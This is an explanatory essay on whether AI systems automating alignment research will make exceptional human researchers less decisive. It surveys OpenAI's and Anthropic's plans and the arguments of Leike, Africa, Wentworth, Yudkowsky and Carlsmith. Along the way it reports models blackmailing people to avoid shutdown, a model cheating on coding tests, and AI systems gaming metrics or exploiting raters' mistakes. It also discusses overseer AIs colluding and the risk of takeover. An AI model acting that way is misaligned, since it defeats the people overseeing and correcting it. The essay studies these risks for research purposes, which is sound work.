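# Whether AI systems doing alignment research will make human alignment talent less decisive

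## The plans to automate alignment research and what they mean for human talent

Alignment research is the work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend, and of checking that they do. Until recently, people did nearly all of it, in small teams at AI companies, universities and nonprofits. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, now intend to give a growing share of it to AI systems. Both aim to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI system that proposes, runs and interprets alignment experiments with little human direction. A company with such a system could do more alignment research by buying more chips.

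If AI systems automate alignment research, some people expect exceptional human researchers to matter less, because machines would supply ideas and labour in bulk. Others expect them to matter more, because good judgement would be the one thing still in short supply. Still others doubt that anyone can safely leave the difficult insights to AI at all.

### What alignment researchers do

Anthropic's work on blackmail by its Claude models is an example of alignment research. In tests, many of the leading models of early 2025 would blackmail people to avoid being shut down. *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026) reports that the company's researchers made training data aimed at this kind of behaviour, and that the rate fell to essentially zero from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onward.

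Much of such a project is execution, which means carrying out a chosen idea by writing code, producing the data, training the model and rerunning the tests. But somebody also has to decide that blackmail deserves the effort ahead of other worrying behaviours, and that a simple fix is worth trying before an elaborate one. Research taste is skill at making these decisions in advance. Leike thinks they take up only a very small fraction of the time spent on alignment research, but that doesn't show how much the results depend on them.

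A task is generally easier to automate when someone can check the result. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, places research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has a clear test of success that experts accept. A fuzzy task, such as working out what a research paper implies, has no clear criteria, and competent experts may disagree about the answer. Fuzzy tasks can still be easy to judge. Anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even though nobody can write down the full rule for deciding. The harder cases are fuzzy tasks that people systematically misjudge. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment has many of these, because nobody can safely release a dangerous system to see whether it misbehaves. For example, counting how often a model resorts to blackmail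 in a test is close to crisp, but judging whether a count of zero predicts the model's behaviour outside the test is fuzzy.

Researchers can sometimes swap a fuzzy question for a crisp one. They cannot yet observe people supervising an AI much smarter than themselves, so as a stand-in they train a strong model with only a weaker model's guidance. This is weak-to-strong supervision, and its usual yardstick is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

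PGR = (strong model's score after weak guidance − weak teacher's score) ÷ (strong model's best possible score − weak teacher's score)

Suppose the weak teacher answers 60% of questions correctly, and the strong model could reach 80% with perfect teaching but reaches 75% with the weak teacher. It recovers 15 of the 20 points, so the PGR is 0.75. An AI agent can work on raising that number for hours without supervision. Someone still has to make the fuzzy judgement of how far the result applies to people supervising superhuman machines.

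### What "automated" can mean

*Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes three kinds of work that are often grouped together as "automating alignment". Empirical research means designing and running experiments once the aim is settled. Conceptual research means working out what to aim for, how to get there and how to measure it. Direct alignment work is the engineering that makes a particular system more aligned, for instance by auditing its training data or supervising it during training.

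Cotton-Barratt expects empirical research to be automated almost by default, because it needs nearly the same skills as the AI research that companies are already automating. Conceptual research is harder to automate because it offers no verifiable signal of progress. Today the people who run alignment experiments usually also design the metrics. Cotton-Barratt notes that this is often the hardest part of the job, but counts it as conceptual. A company could therefore truthfully announce that it had automated empirical alignment research while people still chose every metric the AI systems were optimizing. If empirical work is automated first, designing better metrics may be the most useful work left for people.

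Direct alignment work is already partly automated, since developers use AI feedback to train models to behave better. In the most automated case, Cotton-Barratt imagines an AI system that already cares somewhat about being aligned and reflects on its own updates, so that each one moves it closer to alignment. Humans would then contribute mostly by getting the starting point right, and Cotton-Barratt warns that it would be hard to be confident they had.

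### What it would mean for talent to be decisive

Human talent is decisive to the extent that replacing the strongest researchers with ordinary competent ones would make the outcome worse. This is easy to confuse with how many human hours the work requires.

Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, said in an interview with Filan (2023), *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike*, that he wanted AI to do 99% or 99.9% of the tasks in alignment research. If AI does a share *a* of the work without taking up any human time, each human hour yields 1/(1 − *a*) times as much research. That is 100 times as much at 99% and 1,000 times at 99.9%, though the real gain would be smaller because people also need time to check the AI's work. At the end of 2025, AI was replacing far less human work than this. In an informal poll that Leike mentions, Anthropic's alignment managers would have given up 10–25% of their staff to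 keep their AI assistants and coding tools. These figures don't show whether human talent is decisive, because a field could need only a hundredth of the human hours and still fail for lack of three exceptional people.

How much human talent matters will depend partly on how far the best people outperform ordinary ones at the tasks that remain, and those tasks will change. In the early stage that Bowkis and colleagues describe, people set the targets, judge whether a better score reflects a better-aligned model, and combine the evidence into an overall verdict on safety. In the later stage, AI systems also invent the research paradigms and metrics. The paper's example of a paradigm and its metric is weak-to-strong supervision and PGR, both of which people invented. By then, human researchers would resemble a funding body that reviews the results of its grants. People who are good at that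 are not always the ones who are good at doing research, so the gap between the best and the rest might persist, but with different people at the top. Leike also told Filan that the people who stay in the loop might need very different skills.

Before an automated researcher can take over, people have to build it, align it and establish that it deserves trust. Exceptional people might be decisive for that work and much less so afterwards. If so, any claim about whether talent matters needs to include the period it applies to.

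### From a minimal viable product to Superalignment

The modern version of the plan goes back to 2022, when Leike proposed a "minimal viable product" for alignment, borrowing the start-up term for the simplest version of a product that is already useful. People would build a system just capable and aligned enough to speed up research on aligning its successors. They would not have to solve the whole problem of aligning superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. Scarcity of talent was part of the argument. Leike thought the field had more good ideas than people to pursue them, and that automation would let an organisation make progress by spending money on computing power. The plan also didn't require people to come up with any fundamentally new idea about alignment, provided they could recognise one, perhaps with AI help.

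OpenAI adopted the goal of automating alignment research in *Our approach to alignment research* (August 2022). The philosopher Joe Carlsmith later took up Leike's idea and defined the goal as AI systems that do this research at least as well as top human experts. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, he argues that a field with such systems can do at least as well as it would have with human labour alone, and much faster.

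OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's co-founder and chief scientist. The team aimed to solve the core technical problems of superintelligence alignment within four years by building a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had or had ordered by July 2023, spread over the four years. The promise did not cover computing power it might buy later.

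Aligning the first automated researcher would take three technical steps:

1. Develop a training method that still works where people cannot judge the answers. AI systems would help people evaluate other AI systems (scalable oversight), and researchers would study how models extend what they learn from supervised tasks to unsupervised ones.
2. Validate the resulting model with automated searches for bad behaviour and for warning signs in its internal workings.
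3. Stress-test the whole process by training some models to be misaligned on purpose and confirming that the methods catch the worst of them.

Leike gave Filan a rough timetable. After two years the team should know which techniques would align the automated researcher, and after three it should have mostly finished building it. The team had about 20 people and would probably never exceed a hundred; he expected the growth to come from what he called "millions of virtual people". The team had tried hard to get useful alignment research out of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, but found that it wasn't smart enough.

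Yet in the same announcement, OpenAI asked for "the world's best minds". This fits the plan if talent matters most before the handover, since the team had up to three years of human work to do first. OpenAI wanted people who had succeeded in machine learning, whether or not they had ever worked on alignment, so it was betting on general research ability over experience in the field.

OpenAI also funded outside researchers through *Superalignment Fast Grants*, a $10 million programme run with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is paying researchers to stop superintelligent AI from going rogue* dates the launch to 14 December 2023. The programme offered academic labs, nonprofits and individual researchers $100,000 to $2 million each. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half as a stipend and half for computing and research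 costs. Applicants needed no experience in alignment. The $10 million could fund five grants of the largest size or a hundred of the smallest.

So OpenAI was paying people to do the work it planned to automate. It did so because the plan needed weak-to-strong supervision, scalable oversight and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) before any automated researcher could be trusted, and these were the areas it most wanted to fund. Small grants to newcomers can also widen a field. They make more sense if having more able people helps than if progress depends on a few stars who are already in the field.

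The Superalignment team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded it. According to Fortune (2024), half a dozen people familiar with the team's work said that it never received the promised computing power. The plan was never really tried, so we learn little about whether it could have worked. But the episode does show that the plan depends on a company giving computing power to alignment research when its other teams want it too, which the plan's arithmetic leaves out.

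### Where the plans stand in 2026

Leike kept the same goal when he moved to Anthropic, where, according to Longterm Wiki's *Jan Leike*, he heads the Alignment Science team. In January 2026, he argued that people need to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it, rather than align superintelligence directly. He believes such a model is close. Anthropic has since used automated alignment researchers to work on known alignment failures.

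OpenAI again has a plan with target dates. According to The Information, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said in autumn 2025 that the company expected AI at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and a more advanced AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, says the company has met the intern goal. OpenAI defines a "research intern" as a system that works under human direction and can complete clearly specified pieces of research, including some that would take a skilled person several days.

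That definition covers carrying out research tasks that someone else has defined, but not the judgment to choose them. OpenAI states that people still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Its March 2028 target is also for a general AI researcher, which the company says could double as an alignment researcher. Leike's 2023 timetable had the automated alignment researcher mostly finished by the middle of 2026, so the date has slipped by more than a year and a half, as far as the two targets can be compared. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists dates from mid-2027 to 2035 that leaders of large AI companies have given for fully automated AI research and development.

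In *An Alien Mind*, published the same day, Pachocki (2026) warns that progress in alignment may not sufficiently outpace progress in general intelligence, and that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He attributes part of the difficulty to current training methods, which improve easily measured abilities faster than ones that are hard to quantify. If he is right, AI systems will tend to acquire research skills that are easy to measure before those that are hard to measure. Pachocki also thinks people are unlikely to develop a satisfactory theory of how models generalize from their training soon without help from more powerful AI, which he sees as a reason to direct automated research at alignment. The people directing that research will therefore have to work without such a theory. He wants them to remain involved,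 and considers finding a way to keep them involved harder than building the automated researcher.

Google DeepMind has put less emphasis on a single automated researcher. Shah and Farquhar (2026) write in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that its AGI Safety and Alignment Team is "fully in the midgame" and concentrates more than before on getting its methods into production. Much of the team's research is meant for future systems of roughly human intelligence that would dramatically accelerate progress through advantages such as speed. The team gives no date for handing its own work to such systems and is hiring.

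The team's job advertisement shows how much of the execution coding agents have already taken over. Farquhar and Shah (2026), in *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, say the team wants "excellent people" and cares mostly about how productive they will be with strong coding agents. Candidates may use such agents in every engineering interview, and the team expects most of those who don't to fail. It also looks for people who can make good choices under deep uncertainty. Very few applicants reach the last round.

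## Whether automation makes human judgement less valuable or more

People who expect automation to work disagree about how it will affect the value of the best researchers. Jan Leike and David Africa both expect AI to do nearly all the execution. Leike thinks AI companies can work around a shortage of good human judgement. Africa, a researcher who has tried to forecast how quickly AI will take over each part of the field, thinks that shortage will become the main constraint on alignment research.

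### Leike's case

In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike argues that his modest target, a trustworthy system that matches people at alignment research, is enough. If people can work out how to align a superintelligence, so can a system of equal ability. A company with one such system can run thousands of copies, so ability at that level would stop being scarce.

Leike also thinks people can check the work of a human-level AI researcher, because its overseers are experts in alignment research. A superintelligence, by contrast, might do things that nobody understands, and improving it would then be like raising a score on a test that researchers can neither read nor fully trust. Following a good argument usually takes less talent than inventing one, so if Leike is right, competent reviewers might be enough in places where the field now needs inventive researchers.

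Leike concedes that alignment research as a whole is a hard fuzzy task, and that his team made little progress on training models for such tasks despite working on it for much of 2025. He proposes measuring as much of the field as possible numerically, as performance gap recovered (PGR) already does for weak-to-strong supervision. To measure how aligned a finished model is, one AI agent tries to provoke it into misbehaving, for instance by staging an imminent shutdown, and another model judges the transcript. Leike calls this measure very imperfect but the best available. Where no numerical measure exists, researchers could write a marking scheme, let AI systems optimize against it, fix the loopholes they find, and repeat until a high score requires interesting work.

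Research taste might still be hard to automate. In that case, Leike suggests that developers could train models on examples of good taste. They could also let models try lots of things, including many that a person with better taste would skip, and then filter the findings. Or they could have models replicate the most interesting results many times. If none of this works, people would keep making the decisions that need taste, but they would still get far more done because AI would be doing the engineering.

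His evidence that such a system is close comes from his own team. At the start of 2025, the team wrote most of its research code by hand, and a year later Claude was writing almost all of it. Claude could also run standard jobs such as fine-tuning mostly by itself, and it did most of the transcript reading. Claude models from Sonnet 3.7 onward passed the team's research brainstorming interview.

The interview is the only item on this list that concerns ideas, and it is weak evidence of taste because brainstorming tests a candidate's ability to produce ideas rather than to choose among them. Sonnet 3.7 was also, by Leike's account, prone to cheating on coding tests, and his team was still spending time on taste-based decisions when he wrote.

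Anthropic's alignment managers said in the poll that they would have given up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. If staff were interchangeable, a manager who valued 90% of the team with the tools as much as the whole team without them must think the tools raise each person's output by about 11% (1 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 1.11). For 75% of the team, the figure is 33%. Either gain is modest for tools that write nearly all the code. But staff aren't interchangeable, and managers would presumably give up the people they would miss least, so the poll is little evidence of what the strongest researchers are worth.

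### Whether volume can replace taste

If Leike's suggestion of trying lots of things and filtering them works, it would do the most to make exceptional researchers dispensable. The fullest argument for it is in Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), which followed an experiment in which nine copies of Claude beat two human researchers at weak-to-strong supervision, for about $22 per AI research hour. At such prices, AI systems might "brute force" their way to findings that a researcher with excellent taste would have reached directly. They might also succeed in directions that the researcher would have ruled out early to save effort. Wen, Qiu and colleagues give some support for this in the technical report, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, where they write that the AI systems succeeded in many directions they had expected to fail.

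More attempts can make up for a lack of taste if AI makes each attempt cheap enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one idea in 4 is good when somebody with taste does the picking, and one in 40 is good without taste. Every good idea passes an experimental test, and so do 5% of the bad ones. Finding ten good ideas then takes 40 attempts with taste and 400 without. If AI cuts the cost of each attempt to a twentieth, 400 attempts cost what 20 used to, so the extra attempts are affordable.

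But the 400 attempts include 390 bad ideas, and about 20 of those pass the test. Only 34% of the ideas that pass are good. With taste, there are 30 bad ideas, one or two of them pass, and 87% of the ideas that pass are good. The result depends heavily on how often the test makes this mistake:

| Chance that a bad idea passes | Share of passing ideas that are good, with taste | Share of passing ideas that are good, without taste |
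|---|---|---|
| 20% | 63% | 11% |
| 5% | 87% | 34% |
| 0.5% | 99% | 84% |

Testing more ideas therefore makes up for a lack of taste only where the test is reliable. Getting back to 87% without taste would require a test that passes only one bad idea in 260, instead of one in 20.

Replication can provide some of that reliability. If bad ideas pass by luck, requiring each idea to pass two independent tests cuts the share of bad ideas that pass from 5% to 0.25%, and raises the share of passing ideas that are good from 34% to 91%. Repeating the test doesn't help when a bad idea passes because the test measures the wrong thing, since the idea will pass every time.

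Anthropic similarly concludes that if volume makes up for a lack of taste, the bottleneck in alignment research could move from proposing ideas to evaluating them. Wen and colleagues, who include Leike, say this is already happening, and that the hard part is increasingly designing metrics that AI systems can improve on without overfitting or cheating.

This would change how many talented people the field needs and how much depends on each of them. Somebody has to choose ideas again and again, but one good test can serve for all 400. A company might need only a few people who can design such tests, but if one of them designs a bad test, it will mislead every AI system working on the problem.

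On problems that already have good metrics, expert guidance may not add much. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) found no improvement when AI systems started from experienced researchers' ideas. Wen and colleagues did get better results by giving each copy of Claude a different, deliberately vague starting point, which kept the copies from converging on the same few ideas. Spreading the search out seems to have helped more than pointing it in the right direction.

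### Africa's case

Africa thinks most of the important problems don't have good metrics yet, and that producing them is the hard part. Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, a note dated 14 March, gives five properties that determine how fast AI will automate a research task: how cheaply someone can verify the output, how well specified the task is, how quickly feedback arrives, how much training data exists, and how many fields of knowledge the task combines. These tend to go together, which gives four categories of work:

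1. Specified execution, such as running a standard set of tests on a new model or implementing a published method. Africa expected AI to do nearly all of this within 6 to 12 months, or by March 2027 at the latest.
2. Open-ended technical work within one field, such as designing a test for a new capability or working out what a component inside a model represents. In machine learning, trying many things can partly stand in for intuition. In theoretical work it is harder, because it is difficult to check whether an abstraction has left out something important.
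3. Formalisation, which means turning a vague worry into a precise question. An example is defining "deceptive alignment", roughly a model's pretending to share its developers' aims, so exactly that a researcher could write a test for it and be confident that the test measures the right thing. Africa expected AI help to improve this work by a factor of about two, with no larger jump before September 2027.
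4. Strategic judgement, such as deciding what the field should focus on or how far to trust a model given conflicting evidence. Africa suspects that AI will automate this last.

The forecast for execution has held up so far. Africa assumed that AI agents could do tasks that take people about 14.5 hours, a figure it called probably too high, and its middle scenario forecast about two days by October 2026. Those are 24-hour days, so the forecast amounts to about six working days. In September, OpenAI announced that its system could complete some research tasks of several days, which is roughly in line with the forecast.

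Africa's central claim is that the bottlenecks in alignment research are formalisation and strategic judgement rather than execution. In three of the five research agendas the note covers, researchers say they haven't found the right precise questions. An AI system can propose 20 ways to formalise a concern, but somebody still has to recognise which one captures it. Africa admits that there is little quantitative evidence on how well AI can do this. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) later tested a related skill by having models pick the better of two safety research proposals. Claude Fable 5 matched experienced researchers' preferences 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers and 50% for chance.

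Africa concludes from this that senior researchers with good taste become much more valuable as execution gets cheaper, and that funders should stop paying for execution and support open-ended technical work and formalisation. Africa also suggests, with low confidence, hiring large numbers of people with good taste.

Africa has a professional stake in the answer. The note draws on internal evidence from the UK's AI Security Institute and describes strategic judgement as the core function of Africa's own team. *David Demitri Africa*, a profile from the AI safety training programme MATS, now lists Africa as a research scientist at Resolution. Researchers from the institute and the alignment research group Timaeus founded this nonprofit in 2026, and it is built around human research taste. Anthropic, by contrast, sells the AI that would replace such researchers.

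### What cheap execution does to the value of judgement

Another example with invented numbers shows why Africa expects the returns to rise. A project takes 5 hours of judgement and 95 hours of execution. If AI makes execution 20 times faster, execution takes 4.75 hours and the whole project takes 9.75. Judgement still takes 5 hours, but its share of the project rises from 5% to 51%. Even if execution took no time at all, the project would still take 5 hours.

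So taste can take up a very small fraction of researchers' time today, as Leike says, and still be about to become the bottleneck, as Africa says. But the example only shows that hours of judgement become scarce. Whether *excellent* judgement becomes more valuable depends on what the field needs.

Suppose that one in four of a strong researcher's projects succeeds, compared with one in eight for an ordinary competent researcher, and that automation lets each finish 200 projects a year instead of about 20. The strong researcher's successes rise from about five a year to 50, and the ordinary researcher's from two or three to 25. The ratio stays the same, but the gap grows tenfold. If every extra success makes the world safer, for example because alignment research must keep up with progress in AI capabilities, replacing the strong researcher with the ordinary one does ten times as much harm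 after automation.

Suppose instead that alignment needs a fixed number of successes, say 20. Without automation, the strong researcher takes about four years and the ordinary one about eight. With automation, they take about five months and ten months. Talent then saves about five months rather than four years, and five months would matter only if the deadline were very close.

Leike and Africa reach different conclusions, but their views overlap. Every metric Leike lists exists because somebody did what Africa calls formalisation. Leike's fallback, in which people supply the taste and AI does the engineering, is close to what Africa predicts. Wen and colleagues say they want to hand well-specified problems to AI so that people can spend their time on vaguer and riskier bets, which most need human judgement. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, the LessWrong writer frmsaul (2026) makes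 much the same case for automating any task with a score. People would still have to decide which scores are worth raising and whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models.

How long people will remain better at this than AI is still in dispute. Africa's forecast covers only 18 months and allows for surprises. Better ways to check claims about alignment could turn formalisation into ordinary technical work. Taste might be a kind of search, in which people jump to an answer that a machine could reach by trying the alternatives. Strategic judgement may also matter less than Africa thinks. Africa mentions Joe Carlsmith's view that independent lines of evidence could make the case for a system's safety reasonably easy to verify. If so, people would mostly have to collect and weigh the evidence, and the field could do without much of the judgement that Africa expects to be scarce.

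### Whom employers and funders now seek

Some employers, including Leike's own company, Anthropic, are already hiring as if Africa were right. In autumn 2026, Anthropic opened a paid residency for professors in quantitative fields, technical founders and senior engineers, at an annual rate of $350,000 to $500,000. It said that as models improve, the ability to frame an agenda and judge what is worth doing is increasingly what matters most in AI research. Applicants didn't need a background in machine learning, whereas OpenAI's Superalignment team, hiring in 2023, had wanted people who had succeeded in that field.

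Other employers expect this change too. In late 2025, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS. Technical organisations still mostly wanted people who could quickly run experiments on an existing agenda, but a majority expected people who create new research paradigms to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over routine experiments. These are predictions, and MATS hadn't checked how accurate those in its 2024 report were.

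Teichman's interviewees also said that senior engineers were already getting much more out of AI tools than junior ones, because they could see when AI-written code was badly designed. Junior engineers often accepted badly designed code, which somebody had to rewrite later. In this case, AI widened the gap between stronger and weaker staff.

Funding is moving in the same direction. Resolution plans to hire experienced researchers and, for now, nobody who still needs substantial mentoring. It compares its approach to giving successful professors larger laboratories, with AI systems as the extra staff. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, its philanthropic funder made $52 million of the grant conditional on a combination of hiring success and computing needs, so the funder evidently doesn't think computing power alone will be enough.

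Still, the field remains open to beginners. Anthropic runs a fellowship for technical people regardless of experience, and MATS still welcomes people who have never worked in machine learning. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review from spring 2026, estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete technical research fellowships this year. This influx is one reason senior people are scarce, since each can supervise only a few juniors. Employers would be competing for experienced researchers even if AI couldn't write code. When MATS launched a residency for experienced researchers in August 2026, it justified the programme by saying that hard safety problems require years of concentrated work, and didn't mention automation.

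Today's high demand for expert judgement may also not last. Anthropic's *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow* advertisement offers philosophers, lawyers, economists and other experts $100,000 to $167,000 for four months. Part of their job is to build tests and training environments for questions that have no single checkable answer, so that Claude gets better at answering them. Resolution likewise wants to record how its experts exercise research taste and use that data to improve models' taste. Employers may be paying so much for good judgement now partly because they hope to need less of it from people later.

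## Why critics say the hard insight cannot be delegated

Leike and Africa both assume that somebody at an AI company will recognise good alignment research when an AI system produces it. Some critics doubt this because they think the field still lacks a basic insight into how to align AI that is smarter than people, and that people without the insight couldn't tell whether an AI had found it. If these critics are right, somebody has to understand the problem before anyone can delegate it.

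### Using one AI to control another

In June 2022, the alignment researcher John Wentworth published a short post called "Godzilla Strategies". The name comes from a joke that likens correcting unreliable hardware with unreliable software to asking Godzilla to protect Japan from Mega-Godzilla. Wentworth applied the comparison to plans in which one AI oversees another, two AIs debate in front of a human judge, or a partly aligned AI helps to design its successor.

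Researchers who work on such plans look for ways the plans could fail, such as one AI becoming much stronger than the other or the two colluding, and design a safeguard against each. Wentworth objects that safeguards against known failures don't cover unknown ones. He imagines a mayor of Tokyo whose advisers have an answer to every problem the mayor can think of. Wentworth argues that the mayor should still reject the plan, because something unforeseen will go wrong and nobody will be able to undo the damage.

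Most engineering projects survive unforeseen problems because people notice and fix them. In these plans, people depend on an AI to notice problems that they can't see themselves, so nobody is left to catch the ones it misses. When one AI designs another, people need to know that the designer is aligned. If they had a good way to find that out, they could have used it on the new system directly, so delegating the design leaves the original problem unsolved.

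Several commenters on the post pointed out that engineers routinely build reliable systems from unreliable parts, such as data centres that recover files from failing disks. Wentworth replied that data storage rests on a mature theory that engineers can use to calculate how many errors a given code can detect and correct. Alignment has no such theory. Backups also work best when failures are independent, but two copies of the same model are likely to fail in the same way.

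Another commenter argued that people could make rival AIs compete, as voters do with politicians, by rewarding whichever was more helpful. Wentworth doubted that human favour would count for much once AI reached or passed human level. He would accept AI overseers as an addition to a plan that had already solved the hard parts by other means, such as excellent tools for reading a model's internal workings. But he thought such tools would provide nearly all the safety.

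### Why delegating takes expertise

Wentworth returned to the subject in March 2023, in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* He starts with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert explains that nobody can do this, but the client concludes that it is possible in principle. Wentworth thinks people who hand alignment research to AI would be like this client, because they wouldn't know what they needed or which requests made sense.

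Recognising expertise takes some expertise, so a client who has none can't tell an expert from a confident fraud. In AI training, people who can't distinguish good alignment research from a plausible imitation will reward both. They also won't notice the mistake, so they can't improve by trial and error.

Wentworth gives a deliberately crude example. Someone asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan it has just proposed. Researchers look inside the model, find that it is only predicting what text usually follows such a question, and report that it isn't trying to deceive anyone, so their manager trusts the answer. But a prediction about text is no evidence that the plan will turn out well. Wentworth guessed that at least 30% of the people who want AI to solve alignment would spot this mistake, but he expected real mistakes to be subtler.

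Better software might prevent some of these mistakes. Pilots used to retract the landing gear by accident because its lever looked just like the one for the flaps, until aircraft designers attached a small rubber wheel to the landing gear lever. But the designers had to know which mistake the pilots were making, so better software would need an expert too.

Wentworth therefore sees human expertise as a precondition of automation. He advises anyone who hopes to delegate alignment to AI to get better at alignment first, especially at the problems that will arise only with AI much smarter than people. Someone delegating the work will usually catch a few more errors if they understand it a little better, so competent researchers who study the right problems would also make delegation safer, even without mastering the field. Expertise matters on this argument, but it doesn't follow that only a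 few exceptional people can supply it.

A later review of the post on LessWrong objects that checking an idea is easier than inventing it. If that were generally false, the reviewer adds, a person who solved alignment couldn't convince anyone else, and human research would be in as much trouble as automated research. The reviewer agrees with Wentworth that careless companies might follow whatever confident plan their AI proposed. Delegation might work only if people move one step at a time, think hard about each proposal and have strong protection against deception, which nobody yet knows how to build.

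### How much help would be enough

The forecaster Eli Lifland had already challenged Wentworth on "Godzilla Strategies" in August 2022. Lifland pointed out in his summary of their conversation, *Discussion on utilizing AI for alignment*, that alignment researchers were already using AI whenever they searched Google. He thought it fairly likely that AI too weak to be dangerous could contribute at least half of the field's productivity.

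Wentworth answered that doubling productivity was very unlikely to decide the outcome. He expected people either to solve alignment or to fall short by more than a factor of ten. AI would have to do more than 90% of the work to make up that shortfall.

Lifland accepted the point but remained relatively optimistic about using AI. He thought a share above 90% was less likely than not, though it didn't seem crazy to him, and he was less hopeful than Wentworth about the alternatives. They agreed that these were their main disagreements. Wentworth warned that his remarks were off the cuff, and he didn't explain how he arrived at the factor of ten.

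Leike's target of 99% would easily exceed it. At the end of 2025, Anthropic was still far from that. Even a hundredfold gain would help only if the extra research addressed the hard part of the problem, and Wentworth's later post gives reasons to doubt that it would.

### Yudkowsky's argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks any AI able to make the decisive difference would already be dangerous. He gives his reasons in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022).

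He claims that a serious mistake with a sufficiently capable AI would kill everyone, so people have to succeed on the first attempt that matters. He thinks they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing the simple ideas that work. On this account, people lack the ideas rather than the labour.

Yudkowsky argues that no AI is both too weak to be dangerous and strong enough to keep people safe for long. Keeping them safe would require stopping everyone else from building an unaligned AI. People can't do that now, so they would need an AI that can work out things they can't. Much the same applies to alignment research. If people turn to AI because they can't find the crucial insight, they need a system that outperforms them on that problem, and they must be able to trust it before it has told them how to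 make AI trustworthy.

He also does not think people could make such a system safe by checking its proposals. He argues that if they can foresee everything a plan will do, the AI is much weaker than they are in that area. He compares people checking an AI's plans to people in the thirteenth century looking at the design of an air conditioner. They could study every part and still not understand why cold air comes out, because they don't know the physics. People who rate an AI's answers also make predictable mistakes, and a system trained to please them will learn to exploit those mistakes.

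Yudkowsky's point about checking is strongest for plans whose effects nobody can test beforehand. It is weaker for mathematics, where a person can follow a proof they could never have found. Alignment proposals fall in between, because researchers can try many of them on today's models but can't safely try them on the superintelligence they are meant for.

In a later exchange, Yudkowsky asked how people who can't tell good alignment arguments from bad ones could justifiably trust an AI to report good ones. The reply was that if people can verify whether a problem has been solved, they can train an AI to solve such problems. That works for problems with checkable answers, so the dispute is about how much of alignment consists of such problems.

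Leike answers that people will still understand the work of a human-level AI researcher and needn't get everything right at once. He argues in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* that developers can improve safeguards step by step as models improve. According to the article, progress has been more gradual than some people feared, which gives researchers repeated chances to learn. Yudkowsky still fears that there isn't enough time. Gradual progress weakens his case as long as each model resembles the next, but it doesn't rule out a problem that appears only once AI is capable enough to overpower people.

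### How rare Yudkowsky thinks the talent is

Yudkowsky values exceptional talent even more than Africa does, and has far less hope of finding it. In 2022, he wrote that the field was making no real progress and couldn't have recognised progress if it had occurred, and that a billion dollars of extra funding would produce mostly noise.

He thought a core alignment researcher had to be able to write a list like his from scratch and unprompted, not just read it and agree. He was the only person he knew who met this standard, and he had tried for years to find a replacement. He said the ability was opaque to him, and he didn't know how to teach it.

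He also didn't expect companies to be able to buy this insight. Paying famous geniuses from other fields $5 million each wouldn't work, he argued, because most of them had made their names in fields where people quickly learn whether a result is right. They might do much worse without such feedback, and neither they nor their funders could tell good alignment research from bad. He conceded that very able people, especially those in their twenties who were interested and had done the reading, had a better chance than a random person. He had somewhat more hope for large rewards paid after somebody had done good work. OpenAI's 2023 appeal to machine learning experts and Anthropic's residency for professors are both close to the approach he rejected.

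Yudkowsky's main evidence is that nobody else had written the list. This evidence is weak, because people may have had the same thoughts without publishing them, or may have disagreed with his premises. He considers the possibility that others understood the problem but couldn't write it up, and thinks it unlikely. His test also measures whether a researcher independently reaches his own conclusions. A researcher who found that Yudkowsky was wrong about something basic might do valuable work and still fail the test.

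### Carlsmith's answer

Joe Carlsmith agrees with the critics that evaluation is a central difficulty, but he thinks it is much worse for some kinds of alignment research than for others. In his essay of April 2025, he divides research by how people evaluate it:

- In some fields, they watch a number, such as a model's score on a test.
- In what he calls normal science, which includes most of biology and physics, they interpret experiments and check whether each interpretation predicts the next result.
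- In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, they can only think and argue.

Carlsmith classes much of alignment research as normal science. If an AI claims to have found the cause of a bad behaviour, people can test the claim with another experiment. Scientists have a good record of settling such questions, and companies that want AI to cure diseases will have to learn how to check its scientific work anyway. Alignment also involves conceptual research, which includes overall strategies and theories of how future AI might go wrong. Conceptual research has a much poorer record, with disagreements that last for generations.

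Carlsmith defines conceptual research by which tests are available, not by how inventive the work is. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but he doesn't count it because physicists could check it with mathematics and observation. So a hard insight might be safe to delegate if people could test it once they had it.

He proposes to automate the experimental work first and use it to improve people's ability to judge the rest. AI systems could run huge numbers of experiments on, for example, how to supervise other AI or how models behave beyond their training. If people can grade physics problems at the two easiest levels but not at the third, they can train a model on the first level and test it on the second. The result gives them some idea of how far to trust the model on the third.

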